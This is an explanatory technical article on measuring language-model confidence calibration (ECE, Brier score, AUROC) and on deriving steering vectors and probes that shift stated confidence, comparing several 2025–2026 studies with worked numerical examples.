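# Steering vectors for calibrating language model confidence and risk estimates

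## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be calibrated, and what is a steering vector?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it generates text, which changes the output without retraining. Researchers first used these vectors to change the language of a reply or how readily a model refuses requests, for example, and more recently to change how much confidence it expresses. Language models readily attach numbers such as "95% sure" to their answers, and users tend to trust those numbers. A model is calibrated when the numbers match outcomes over many cases, so that about 80% of the answers it marks as 80% certain are right. Many models are poorly calibrated, and steering is one proposed remedy.

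### Stated confidence, token probabilities and stated risk

A model's stated confidence is the probability it gives, in its reply, that its answer is correct. Researchers ask the model for this probability as a number, or as a phrase that they convert to a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a prompt to each multiple-choice question asking for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) offers seven options from "very low" to "very high" and assigns them evenly spaced values between 0 and 1.

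Token-probability confidence is the probability a language model assigns to the token that gives its answer. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a score, the logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the token "B" as its answer, its token-probability confidence in B is 0.7. A variant called P(True) uses the probability the model assigns to the token "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Both methods need access to the logits, which companies that sell models through an interface often withhold.

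The two measures can differ widely, and neither is reliably better. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems and found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 68 points for token probabilities and 15 for stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the chat version of the same model on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, and found the opposite, with 17 points for token probabilities and 51 for stated percentages. Part of the difference comes from the study design, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence in each of the four options, three of which are always wrong.

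Stated risk is the probability a model gives to an event in the world, such as a death, a loan default or an election result, rather than to its own answer being correct. Even a perfect forecaster could often give only the true chance of such an event. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) introduces LifeEval, a test that falls between confidence and risk. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. For the one-year window, the models gave 34.2% on average, while the real figure was 9.6%. Risk scores for people described in survey records also require the model to estimate the chance of an event, but without first making a guess of its own.

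### How researchers measure calibration

Calibration is a property of a group of cases. Nobody can tell from one wrong answer whether 80% was a bad number. The usual procedure sorts cases into bins by their stated probability, most often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of cases that turned out true. A plot of one against the other is a reliability curve, and a calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot to one number:

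ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |pₖ − oₖ|

Here N is the number of cases, nₖ is the number in bin k, pₖ is the average stated probability in that bin, and oₖ is the share of those cases that turned out true. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

The bars around the difference discard its sign, so ECE does not show whether a model is too sure or too hesitant. Many papers therefore also report the plain difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence. ECE also depends on where the bins lie. Suppose a model gives 61% on ten questions and gets five right, and gives 69% on another ten and gets eight right. One bin from 60% to 70% holds all twenty, with average confidence 65% and accuracy 65%, and the ECE is zero. Put a boundary at 65% and it becomes 0.11. ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer the Brier score for this reason:

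Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)² over all cases, where pᵢ is the stated probability for case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer was right or the event happened and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the calculation doesn't require grouping predictions into bins. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the true probability is q and the model states p, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q.

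Users want probabilities to have good discrimination as well as good calibration. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate the cases that turn out true from those that do not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. Calibration and discrimination need to be reported separately. For example, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

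An example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 right, and its stated confidence might follow any of three patterns.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Squared calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% on all 100 questions | 0.57 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.485 | 0.50 |
| 20% on all 100 questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
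| 60% on 25 questions (15 right), 6.7% on 75 (5 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.16 | 0.107 | 0.81 |

A constant 77% is badly overconfident, and a real model can be similarly overconfident. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.570 and a Brier score of 0.495 for the small model Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions. A constant 20% has a perfect ECE but doesn't help a user decide which of the 100 answers to trust, because it conveys only the base rate, the overall share of right answers. The mixed pattern has the same perfect ECE and does help, because it picks out 25 questions on which the model is right more often than not.

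The middle columns explain why the Brier score can tell these patterns apart. Within a group of cases that all carry the stated probability pₖ, the average squared error is (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ): a penalty for missing the group's true rate, plus the scatter of outcomes around that rate. Average this over all groups, write o for the overall base rate, and the total rearranges into

Brier = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

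or calibration error minus resolution plus outcome variance. (Calibration error here uses squared gaps, where ECE uses absolute ones.) Resolution measures how far the groups' true rates spread around the base rate, and it is the part that rewards discrimination. For the mixed pattern it is 0.25 · 0.40² + 0.75 · 0.133² = 0.053, and 0 − 0.053 + 0.16 gives the Brier score of 0.107. Outcome variance depends only on how many answers were right, so no change to the stated numbers can touch it. When stated probabilities vary inside a bin the identity holds only approximately.

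So a method that lowers ECE may not give the user anything to act on, because it may have only replaced a confidence of 77% with one of 20%.

### How far current models are off

The broadest recent measurement is by Michael and colleagues, who fixed their analyses in advance and tested 11 models, mostly released in 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models gave their preferred answer 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. That nine-point gap averages over errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test. On science trivia and reading comprehension they did very well and were underconfident, with one small model as the exception. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues give the simplest explanation, which is that if confidence tracks accuracy only loosely,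 it falls too little when questions get harder and rises too little when they get easier. Lowering every confidence estimate by the same amount would then improve calibration on hard questions but worsen it on easy ones.

Brier scores vary widely among newer models. On the 200 private questions of ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores among 15 models, both 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse, scoring 0.367. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence every time. These scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration, because once a model gets more than half its answers right, higher accuracy improves its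 score by reducing the variance of its outcomes. But a model that scores worse than random guessing has a problem with its confidence estimates.

Strong performance on a task does not guarantee good calibration either. On a task of filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of about 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and 0.27 for Gemini 3, the second-best performer. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several flagship models a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 and was right 97.1% of the time. Claude Fable 5 had the same accuracy but stated only 89.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8 and was right 84.3% of the time. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions and was run by a single author at a company, so the exact figures deserve little weight.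 Still, only some language models are overconfident, and the same model can err in either direction depending on the questions.

Much of the overconfidence seems to enter after pretraining. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it on example conversations (instruction tuning) and on human judgements of its replies (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, using token probabilities to measure confidence. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 0.131. Wrapping the question in the chat template, the markers that separate user from assistant, brought the total rise in ECE to 0.158. The rise varied widely by model. ECE went from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. *The Alignment Paradox*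 (2026) reports a similar rise in ECE over 22,267 factual queries, from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama 3.1 8B.

These comparisons concern token probabilities. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead asked models to state a percentage for every answer option, calibration was poor in the six base models, with an average ECE of about 0.39, and worse in the chat versions, at about 0.61. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models' token probabilities are well calibrated when the models answer at once, but poorly calibrated in mathematics when they first write out their reasoning.

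Researchers have proposed several explanations for why post-training does this, but they haven't agreed on how much each contributes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Leng and colleagues that the reward models used in RLHF tend to favour confident replies whether or not they are correct. Their own experiment also found an "ownership bias", in which stated confidence in the same answer was about 18 percentage points higher when it appeared as the model's own turn than when it appeared as the user's. A position paper, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), points to incentives. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a developer who trains for benchmark scores rewards guessing.

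### The residual stream, steering and probes

Steering acts inside the model, before any number reaches the page. Current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that keep one long vector for every token position. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at its own position. Neither overwrites the vector. As Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, sets out, leaving aside a rescaling step, each adds its output to what is already there:

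h′ = h + attention(h and earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

This running sum is the residual stream. Because later layers only add to it, anything that an experimenter adds at layer 20 is still part of the sum that layer 21 and all later layers read. The experimenter picks a layer and some token positions, and replaces h there with

h + α·v

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, sets the size and sign of the push. The usual v is the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting groups of examples. The method rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in this space, so that moving along a direction strengthens the concept and moving against it weakens the concept.

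Miao and Ungar used a vector for expressed confidence to move Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on trivia questions from 48% down to 18% at α = −0.75 and up to 88% at α = +0.75. Values of α are not comparable between papers. Miao and Ungar rescale v to the average length of the activations at its layer, so α = 0.5 means a push half as long as a typical activation. Zhao and colleagues do not rescale the raw difference, and they subtract it from the outputs of ten selected model components instead of adding it to the whole stream.

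Some writers use "calibrating a steering vector" to mean choosing α. This is tuning, and it applies equally to a vector that makes a model answer in German. It doesn't concern whether probabilities match frequencies, so a carefully tuned confidence vector can leave a model as miscalibrated as before.

Unlike a steering vector, which changes the residual stream, a probe only reads from it. A probe is a small model, usually a weighted sum w·h + b, that researchers train to predict some quantity from the activations. Miao and Ungar train theirs to predict how often the language model gets a question right over 50 attempts, using ridge regression, which fits the weights by least squares with a penalty on large ones. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but finding out whether the language model uses it when stating its confidence requires an intervention such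 as steering.

The vector, the probe and the steering strength α all depend on data, so it is easy to overestimate a method's performance by accident. The standard safeguard is to split the questions into three sets with no overlap. Researchers use activations from the training questions to build the vector and the probe, and they use the validation questions to compare layers and strengths. They leave the test questions unused until every choice is final, so only those questions give a fair estimate of performance on new ones. Miao and Ungar split their data this way. In one procedure they try 41 strengths, from −2 to +2 in steps of 0.1. The strength that scores best on any finite set of questions does so partly by luck, so picking it on the test questions would have made the method's calibration look better than it was.

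## How is a confidence direction derived from contrasting outputs?

To build a steering vector for French, a researcher averages a model's activations on French text and subtracts its average activations on English text. Using the same method for calibration would require a group of well-calibrated outputs and a group of poorly calibrated ones, but a single output can't belong to either group because calibration is a property of many cases together.

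### Why calibration has no contrast of its own

One approach is to score every answer by its squared error and call the answers with the largest errors poorly calibrated. That group mixes wrong answers with high confidence, which should be lowered, and right answers with low confidence, which should be raised.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. The first is +1 when the model states high confidence and −1 when it states low confidence. The second is +1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong.

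| Answer | Activation (confidence, correctness) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | (+1, +1) | small |
| Hesitant and wrong | (−1, −1) | small |
| Confident and wrong | (+1, −1) | large |
| Hesitant and right | (−1, +1) | large |

If all four kinds of answer are equally common, the small-error group and the large-error group both average to (0, 0), so the steering vector is zero. Computing the direction another way wouldn't help, because no straight line separates the two groups.

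When one kind of mistake is more common than the other, the vector is no longer zero, but it reflects the more common mistake. Suppose 90% of the large-error answers are confident and wrong, while the small-error group stays balanced. The large-error group averages (0.8, −0.8), and subtracting this from the small-error average gives (−0.8, 0.8). Adding this vector lowers confidence on every question, including those where the model was right and already too hesitant.

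Zhao and colleagues faced a similar cancellation problem in real models. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer in the prompt with the true one. The model's confidence fell sharply on some questions and rose on others. Averaging over all the questions would have pulled the measured effect towards zero, so they analysed the two groups separately. None of the ten model components that mattered most in one group were among the top ten in the other.

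Comparing a whole set of calibrated forecasts with a whole set of overconfident ones has the same problem. The difference between their average activations is still largely a direction for lower confidence, plus whatever else distinguishes the two sets of questions or prompts.

Most researchers contrast outputs using features that individual outputs have, such as a high number or a hedged sentence. The resulting vector can raise or lower confidence, but it doesn't indicate how confident the model should be. Researchers address calibration later, when they use questions with known answers to choose the steering strength.

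### High and low confidence on the same question

Miao and Ungar get one model to state both high and low confidence on the same question. They ask the model for the chance, from 0 to 100, that it can solve a problem, and tell it not to solve the problem. They run each question under 11 framings. Ten add a note to the prompt, such as an instruction that the model should assume it is probably wrong unless the problem is trivially simple, or a description of the model as a capable problem solver. The eleventh is the plain prompt, which they expected to produce confidence of 95 to 100% based on a pilot study.

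For question q under framing k, they record the activation h(q,k) at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its number. Runs with a stated confidence above 0.75 form the high set H(q), and runs below 0.25 form the low set L(q). Everything in between drops out. A question qualifies if it has at least one run in each set, and its contrast is

δ(q) = mean of h(q,k) over H(q) − mean of h(q,k) over L(q)

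The steering vector v is the average of δ(q) over all qualifying questions. Miao and Ungar then rescale it to

v̂ = n̄ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and n̄ is the average length of the activations at that layer.

Subtracting within each question removes anything constant for that question, such as its topic or difficulty. For example, suppose activations have two coordinates. The first depends on the question and equals 10 for question A, which is easy, and 2 for question B, which is hard. The second equals 3 when stated confidence is high and 1 when it is low. The model answers each question four times, giving high confidence in three of the runs for A and one of the runs for B.

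| | High-confidence runs | Low-confidence runs | High minus low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A (easy) | three at (10, 3) | one at (10, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Question B (hard) | one at (2, 3) | three at (2, 1) | (0, 2) |
| All runs pooled | average (8, 3) | average (4, 1) | (4, 2) |

Pooling the runs gives (4, 2), which points more towards easy questions than towards high confidence. Its cosine similarity with the true confidence direction is only 0.45, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Averaging the two paired differences gives (0, 2), which has no difficulty component.

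Pairing doesn't remove the effect of framing, however. Miao and Ungar write that their design controls for framing, but they vary the framing to produce high and low confidence. Suppose a third coordinate in the example equals 1 when the prompt contains a cautionary note and 0 otherwise. If all low-confidence runs come from cautionary prompts and all high-confidence runs from the others, the paired difference becomes (0, 2, −1), so the vector also contains a direction for "no cautionary note in the prompt". The problem shrinks if the same note leads to high confidence on some questions and low confidence on others, because its contributions then partly cancel. A cleaner check would be to sample one fixed prompt many times and contrast the high- and low-confidence runs.

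The thresholds also exclude any question on which no note can move the model's confidence from above 75% to below 25%, so the vector comes from questions where confidence is easy to change. There is also some doubt about which method produced the published steering results. The paper's methods section gives thresholds of 0.75 and 0.25, while its description of the main experiment refers to a contrast between the top and bottom quarters of activations.

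### A wrong answer against an inserted one

Zhao and colleagues ask a model a factual question, then ask it in a second turn to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they make a copy of the conversation that replaces the model's answer with the true one and keeps every other token the same.

Comparing stated numbers would be too coarse for what follows, because they need a quantity that changes smoothly with the activations. They use the gap between the model's logits for high and low numbers at the position where it is about to state its confidence:

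G = mean logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − mean logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

For numbers that span several tokens, they use the logit of the first token. They subtract the logits of the low numbers because an intervention that damages the model may lower the logits of all numbers together, which would look like reduced confidence if G contained only the high ones. On PopQA, the changes in G and stated confidence after inserting the true answer had a correlation of 0.82 for Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model from Alibaba, and 0.73 for Llama 3.2 3B.

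They then keep only the questions on which G drops sharply when they insert the true answer. On these questions, the model was confident in a wrong answer and loses that confidence when given the right one.

The next step finds the parts of the model that produce the drop. Qwen 2.5 3B has 527,743 possible connections between its attention heads and MLPs. Zhao and colleagues score the connection from component a to component b as

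score(a→b) = (gradient of G with respect to b's input) · (a's output with the wrong answer − a's output with the true answer)

The gradient measures how strongly G responds to a small change in what b receives, and the second factor measures how much a's output changed. A connection scores highly only if both are large and point the same way. The gradient at a single point can be close to zero for an important component that is already saturated, so the method averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts. It then ranks components by summing the scores for each one and averaging over questions.

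In Qwen, nearly all of the top ten components were MLPs in the last third of the network. In Llama, several early MLPs also ranked highly, but replacing their activations one at a time left G unchanged. The ranking therefore includes components that carry the signal as well as components that drive it.

For each of the top ten components c, Zhao and colleagues compute a separate vector at the last token of the prompt:

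v(c) = mean over questions of [output of c with the wrong answer − output of c with the true answer]

Steering subtracts α·v(c) from the component's output. At α = 1, the average output on the selected questions equals the average with the true answer in place, so α has a natural meaning without rescaling.

These pairs are more closely matched than Miao and Ungar's because the question and instructions are identical in both conditions. To test whether the vector captures the difference between being wrong and being right, Zhao and colleagues inserted other answers in an experiment on Qwen. One of their examples asks for Henry Feilden's occupation, which the model had given as "architect".

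| Inserted answer | Example | Average change in G |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Another wording of the true answer | political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell as much for "board game" as for the correct answer. The contrast therefore isolates the difference between an answer the model chose and one it did not, as Zhao and colleagues also conclude. The effect differs from the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, because here both answers appear in the model's own turn.

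The contrast limits the vector in two further ways. The vector comes only from confident errors of one kind, but the method applies it to every question, including those the model answers correctly. It also depends somewhat on the wording of the confidence question. When Zhao and colleagues tried three other wordings, six to eight of the original top ten components stayed in the top ten.

### Ranking answers by confidence

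A simpler method is to let the model answer normally and sort the results. This avoids adding notes to the prompt or replacing the model's answer, both of which create conditions that would rarely occur in use. Kumaran (2026) uses this method in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, testing Google's open model Gemma 4 31B on 2,000 four-option factual questions. After each answer, Kumaran uses a separate prompt to have the model choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Kumaran also computes token-probability confidence from the logits of the four options, after dividing them by a constant fitted on other questions to reduce ECE.

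Kumaran computes one steering vector as the difference between the average activations on the 100 trials with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest. The same procedure with token probabilities gives a second vector. Both use activations from the token immediately after the answer, a position that earlier experiments had linked to the confidence report. A probe at that token predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later withhold its answer from a user, compared with 0.68 for a probe at the end of the question.

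Having two vectors from the same trials makes it possible to ask how much they share. Between layers 31 and 40 of Gemma 4, their cosine similarity was 0.35 to 0.48. Kumaran splits the stated-confidence vector s into a part along the token-probability vector t and a remainder at right angles to it:

s_orth = s − (s·t / ‖t‖²) · t

At these similarities, the remainder keeps 88 to 94% of the length of s, so most of the stated-confidence vector is orthogonal to the token-probability vector. In the older Gemma 3 27B, the similarity reached about 0.80, and the remainder would have kept only 60% of the length. Kumaran judged that too little to interpret and did not steer with the remainder.

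This method is simple, but its high and low groups contain different questions, so the vector may partly point towards easy questions or familiar topics, as in the pooled row of the earlier example. Taking the remainder doesn't solve this, because it removes only what lies along t. A topic on which the model's stated confidence is high but its token probabilities are not would remain in s_orth.

Ties also make it hard to rank trials by stated confidence. On a harder set of questions, more than 98% of Gemma 4's numerical ratings were exactly 100, so any choice of the top 100 trials would be arbitrary. The ten verbal classes spread the ratings out more, but the top class can still contain more than 100 trials.

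### Hedged against assertive wording

A model can also express doubt without giving a number. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) look for a direction that separates hedged answers, such as "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth", from direct ones, such as "Bournemouth". They ask a model short factual questions, tell it to hedge when it is unsure, and sample several answers to each question. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how decisive it sounds. The question's verbal uncertainty is one minus the average score.

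They sort questions by this number and take both ends of the list. The vector is

r = mean of h(x) over hedged questions − mean of h(x) over assertive questions

scaled to length 1, where h(x) is the activation at the last token of question x. For their steering experiments they define the groups by cut-offs of at least 0.9 for hedged and at most 0.05 for assertive. The sign is the reverse of Miao and Ungar's, so adding the vector makes the model sound less sure.

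As in Kumaran's design, the two groups contain different questions, and here the activation comes from before the model starts its answer. The direction might represent a plan to hedge, but it might equally represent an obscure subject or a name the model has rarely seen.

The scoring adds another confound. The judge is instructed to give a decisiveness of 0 to any reply that avoids the question, so "I don't know" counts as the most uncertain answer possible. Ji and colleagues also note that the models rarely express doubt without refusing to answer. The hedged end of the list therefore probably contains many refusals, and if so, the vector partly separates answering from not answering. One of their examples fits this explanation. When asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East, the unsteered model correctly names the Harlem River. At a steering strength of 0.70, its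 answer expresses uncertainty but still names the Harlem. At 1.4, it replies that it cannot verify the name.

Ji and colleagues checked whether the direction depends on the judge model. Two other judges gave similar vectors from the middle layers onwards, as did a method without a judge, which measures how closely an answer resembles a list of typical expressions of doubt. The vector is therefore unlikely to reflect the quirks of one judge. However, these checks don't separate hedging from refusing, because the list includes "I simply don't know" and "No idea, sorry".

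When the vector is scaled to length 1, the same α can be a large push in one model and a negligible one in another, because activations are much longer in some models than in others. Ji and colleagues give this as the reason Qwen 2.5 7B responded less than Llama and Mistral. When they later varied the strength by question, they capped α at 0.4 for Mistral 7B and at 4.0 for Llama 3.1 70B. Miao and Ungar rescale the vector to the average activation length, which removes most of this variation.

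### Learning the signed error

The cancellation in the four-answer table came from throwing away the sign of the error. A steering method called CORAL, published in 2026, works instead from the residual, the gap between the ideal probability and the one the model predicted:

r = y − p

Here y (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and p are the same as in the Brier score. Suppose confident answers carry p = 0.9 and hesitant ones p = 0.1. The residual is then −0.9 for a confident wrong answer and +0.9 for a hesitant right one, while for the other two kinds of answer it is +0.1 and −0.1. In the two-coordinate picture, one weighted sum reproduces all four values exactly:

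r = −0.4 · (confidence coordinate) + 0.5 · (correctness coordinate)

So a linear probe can learn the signed error from the same four points that no line could divide into good and bad.

The residual of a single answer still isn't a measure of calibration. On a question the model gets right 70% of the time, a perfectly calibrated 0.7 leaves a residual of +0.3 or −0.7, depending on luck. But a probe trained by least squares learns the average residual among answers with similar activations, and that average is

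E[y − p | h] = P(right | h) − p

This is the calibration gap for a group of cases defined by their activations. In effect, the probe gives a single output the group it lacks on its own. The probe needs many labelled answers because each label is noisy. Miao and Ungar reduce similar noise in their accuracy probe by using 50 attempts per question.

Such a probe can be used as a steering vector, with weights of (−0.4, 0.5) in the example. Moving a confident wrong answer along this direction lowers its confidence, as it should, but a hesitant right answer needs a push the other way. Either push also changes the correctness coordinate, which may disturb whatever the model uses that coordinate for. A researcher can avoid this by using the probe only to decide how far to push and a separate confidence vector to do the pushing. Deriving the probe's direction also requires a known right answer for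 every training question, whereas Miao and Ungar's confidence vector and Ji and colleagues' hedging vector can be derived without known answers.

### Mean differences, principal components and classifiers

Once the contrast is chosen, there are several ways to extract a direction from the two groups of activations. The usual one is to subtract the mean of one group from the mean of the other. Another is to take the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. A third is to train a linear classifier or a ridge probe to predict the label and use its weights as the direction.

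These can disagree badly. Suppose that going from low to high confidence raises both of two coordinates by 2. Within each group, the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second, which also depends on much else, has a variance of 9. With equal groups and independent coordinates, the three methods give these directions, each scaled to length 1:

| Method | Direction |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | (0.71, 0.71) |
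| Linear classifier | (0.99, 0.11) |
| First principal component | (0.12, 0.99) |

The difference in means is the average change that accompanies higher confidence. The classifier, here linear discriminant analysis, divides each coordinate of that difference by the coordinate's variance, so it relies almost entirely on the first coordinate, which gives the same information with less noise. The principal component is computed without the labels and follows the noisy coordinate. It matches the confidence direction only when confidence is the largest source of variation in the data, and its sign is arbitrary. Hedged and assertive questions form two clear clusters in Ji and colleagues' plot of principal components, but the plot includes only questions from the two ends of their scale. Leaving out the middle makes the difference between the groups a larger share of the total variation.

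A ridge probe lies between the first two methods. Its weights are

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the activations with their overall mean subtracted, y holds the labels and λ is the penalty on large weights. With two groups, Xᵀy points along the difference in means. A very large λ leaves that direction almost unchanged, whereas a small λ lets the inverse shrink the noisy directions, as the classifier does. Two ridge probes trained on the same activations can therefore point in different directions merely because their penalties differ.

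The classifier works better for reading confidence from the activations because it relies most on the least noisy coordinates. But in the example, steering along the classifier's direction would raise the first coordinate and barely change the second, a combination the model rarely produces on its own. The difference in means stays closer to changes that occur naturally, and Miao and Ungar, Zhao and colleagues, Kumaran, and Ji and colleagues all steer with it.

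Subtracting one group's average activation from the other's gives a reliable direction only with enough trials. If each of d coordinates varies independently by σ within a group, the random error in the difference between two averages of n trials has a typical length of σ√(2d/n). With 100 trials per group and 5,000 coordinates, that is 10σ. If the real difference is shorter than this, more than half of the vector's squared length is noise. This is only a rough guide, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but it is a reason to be cautious about vectors from small groups.

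The choice of method can also affect conclusions about what a model represents. Miao and Ungar compared directions for confidence and accuracy in the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B. With ridge probes, the two directions were almost at right angles in every layer, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. With differences in means, the similarity reached 0.26 at layer 21. However, the accuracy probe used activations from a prompt that asked only for an answer, while both differences in means came from the prompt that asked only for confidence. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between the two results comes from the method and how much from the prompt.

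## Do these directions carry knowledge of being right, or only the habit of sounding sure?

A confidence vector changes how sure a model sounds, but improving calibration also requires information about which answers are likely to be right. Researchers disagree about how much of that information the activations contain and whether stated confidence depends on it. Miao and Ungar argue that the information is present and that the model fails to report it. Kumaran argues that stated confidence mainly reflects whether the model will stand by its answer.

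### A signal of accuracy

Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe reads the last token of a prompt that asks only for an answer, before the model has written anything. At layer 21 of the base Qwen 2.5 7B model, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the share of 50 attempts that were correct. The average outputs for right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, that gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91. On test questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy, and a similar probe for stated confidence explained up to 85% of the variance in confidence.

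A probe can predict a model's accuracy even if the model has not assessed itself. The activations at the end of a problem reflect its topic, its length and the kind of mathematics it needs, all of which help to predict how often the model will succeed. A person who saw only the problems could make some of the same predictions. Training a probe to predict Qwen's accuracy from a different model's activations could help separate the two explanations. If it worked equally well, the signal would be the difficulty of the question rather than anything specific to Qwen.

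Kumaran found a much weaker signal in Gemma 4 31B on four-option factual questions. One probe predicted whether the answer was right, and another predicted whether the model would later withhold it from a user.

| What the probe predicts | AUROC at the end of the question | AUROC just after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Whether the model will withhold the answer | 0.68 | 0.94 |

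The probe's score of 0.66 is about what Kumaran got by combining the model's stated confidence with its token probabilities. So the probe found almost nothing about correctness in the activations that the model's outputs did not already show.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Miao and Ungar's prompts are written for mathematics problems, which often look as hard as they are, whereas the wording of a question about an obscure fact gives little indication of whether the model has learned the fact. Kumaran also takes the early reading before the answer options appear. Kumaran's labels are noisier than averages over 50 attempts, because they come from one attempt per question and a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The correlation of 0.80 is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe would perform on factual questions.

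### Two directions at right angles

If a model's stated confidence depended on its accuracy signal, the directions for the two should overlap. Miao and Ungar found a similarity of under 0.04 between their probes for stated confidence and accuracy, which they take as evidence that the model represents the two separately.

That number is weaker evidence than it looks. Qwen 2.5 7B's residual stream has 3,584 coordinates, so two random directions in it typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√3584, or 0.017. Noise in either probe also pushes the similarity towards zero. Even two probes at right angles can give strongly correlated outputs. For example, if one probe reads only the first coordinate and the other only the second, their cosine similarity is zero, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.9 if the two coordinates do across questions.

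Miao and Ungar ran further checks to deal with this problem, using the same activations for accuracy and confidence. This removes the difference in prompts that complicates their main comparison. They reduced the activations to 200 dimensions, fitted a probe, removed its direction, and fitted another to what was left, repeating this until they had ten directions for accuracy and ten for confidence. The average angle between the two sets was between 76.0° and 79.6°, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1° for random sets of the same size.

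They also compared what the accuracy and confidence directions predict. The strongest correlation between a combination of accuracy directions and a combination of confidence directions was 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers, and the highest in any layer was 0.40. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96 to 99% of its explained variance, while removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72 to 96%, depending on the layer.

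These checks support a large but incomplete separation. However, the accuracy directions alone explained only 17 to 28% of the variance in accuracy, and poorly estimated directions look random whether or not the underlying ones are related.

### Solving and rating in one reply

The relationship also depends on the prompt. Miao and Ungar's similarity of up to +0.26, computed with differences in means, came from a prompt for confidence alone. With a single prompt for both a rating and a solution, the similarity was negative in every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model wrongly treats signs of effort on a hard problem as signs of engagement, which raises its confidence on the problems that are hardest for it.

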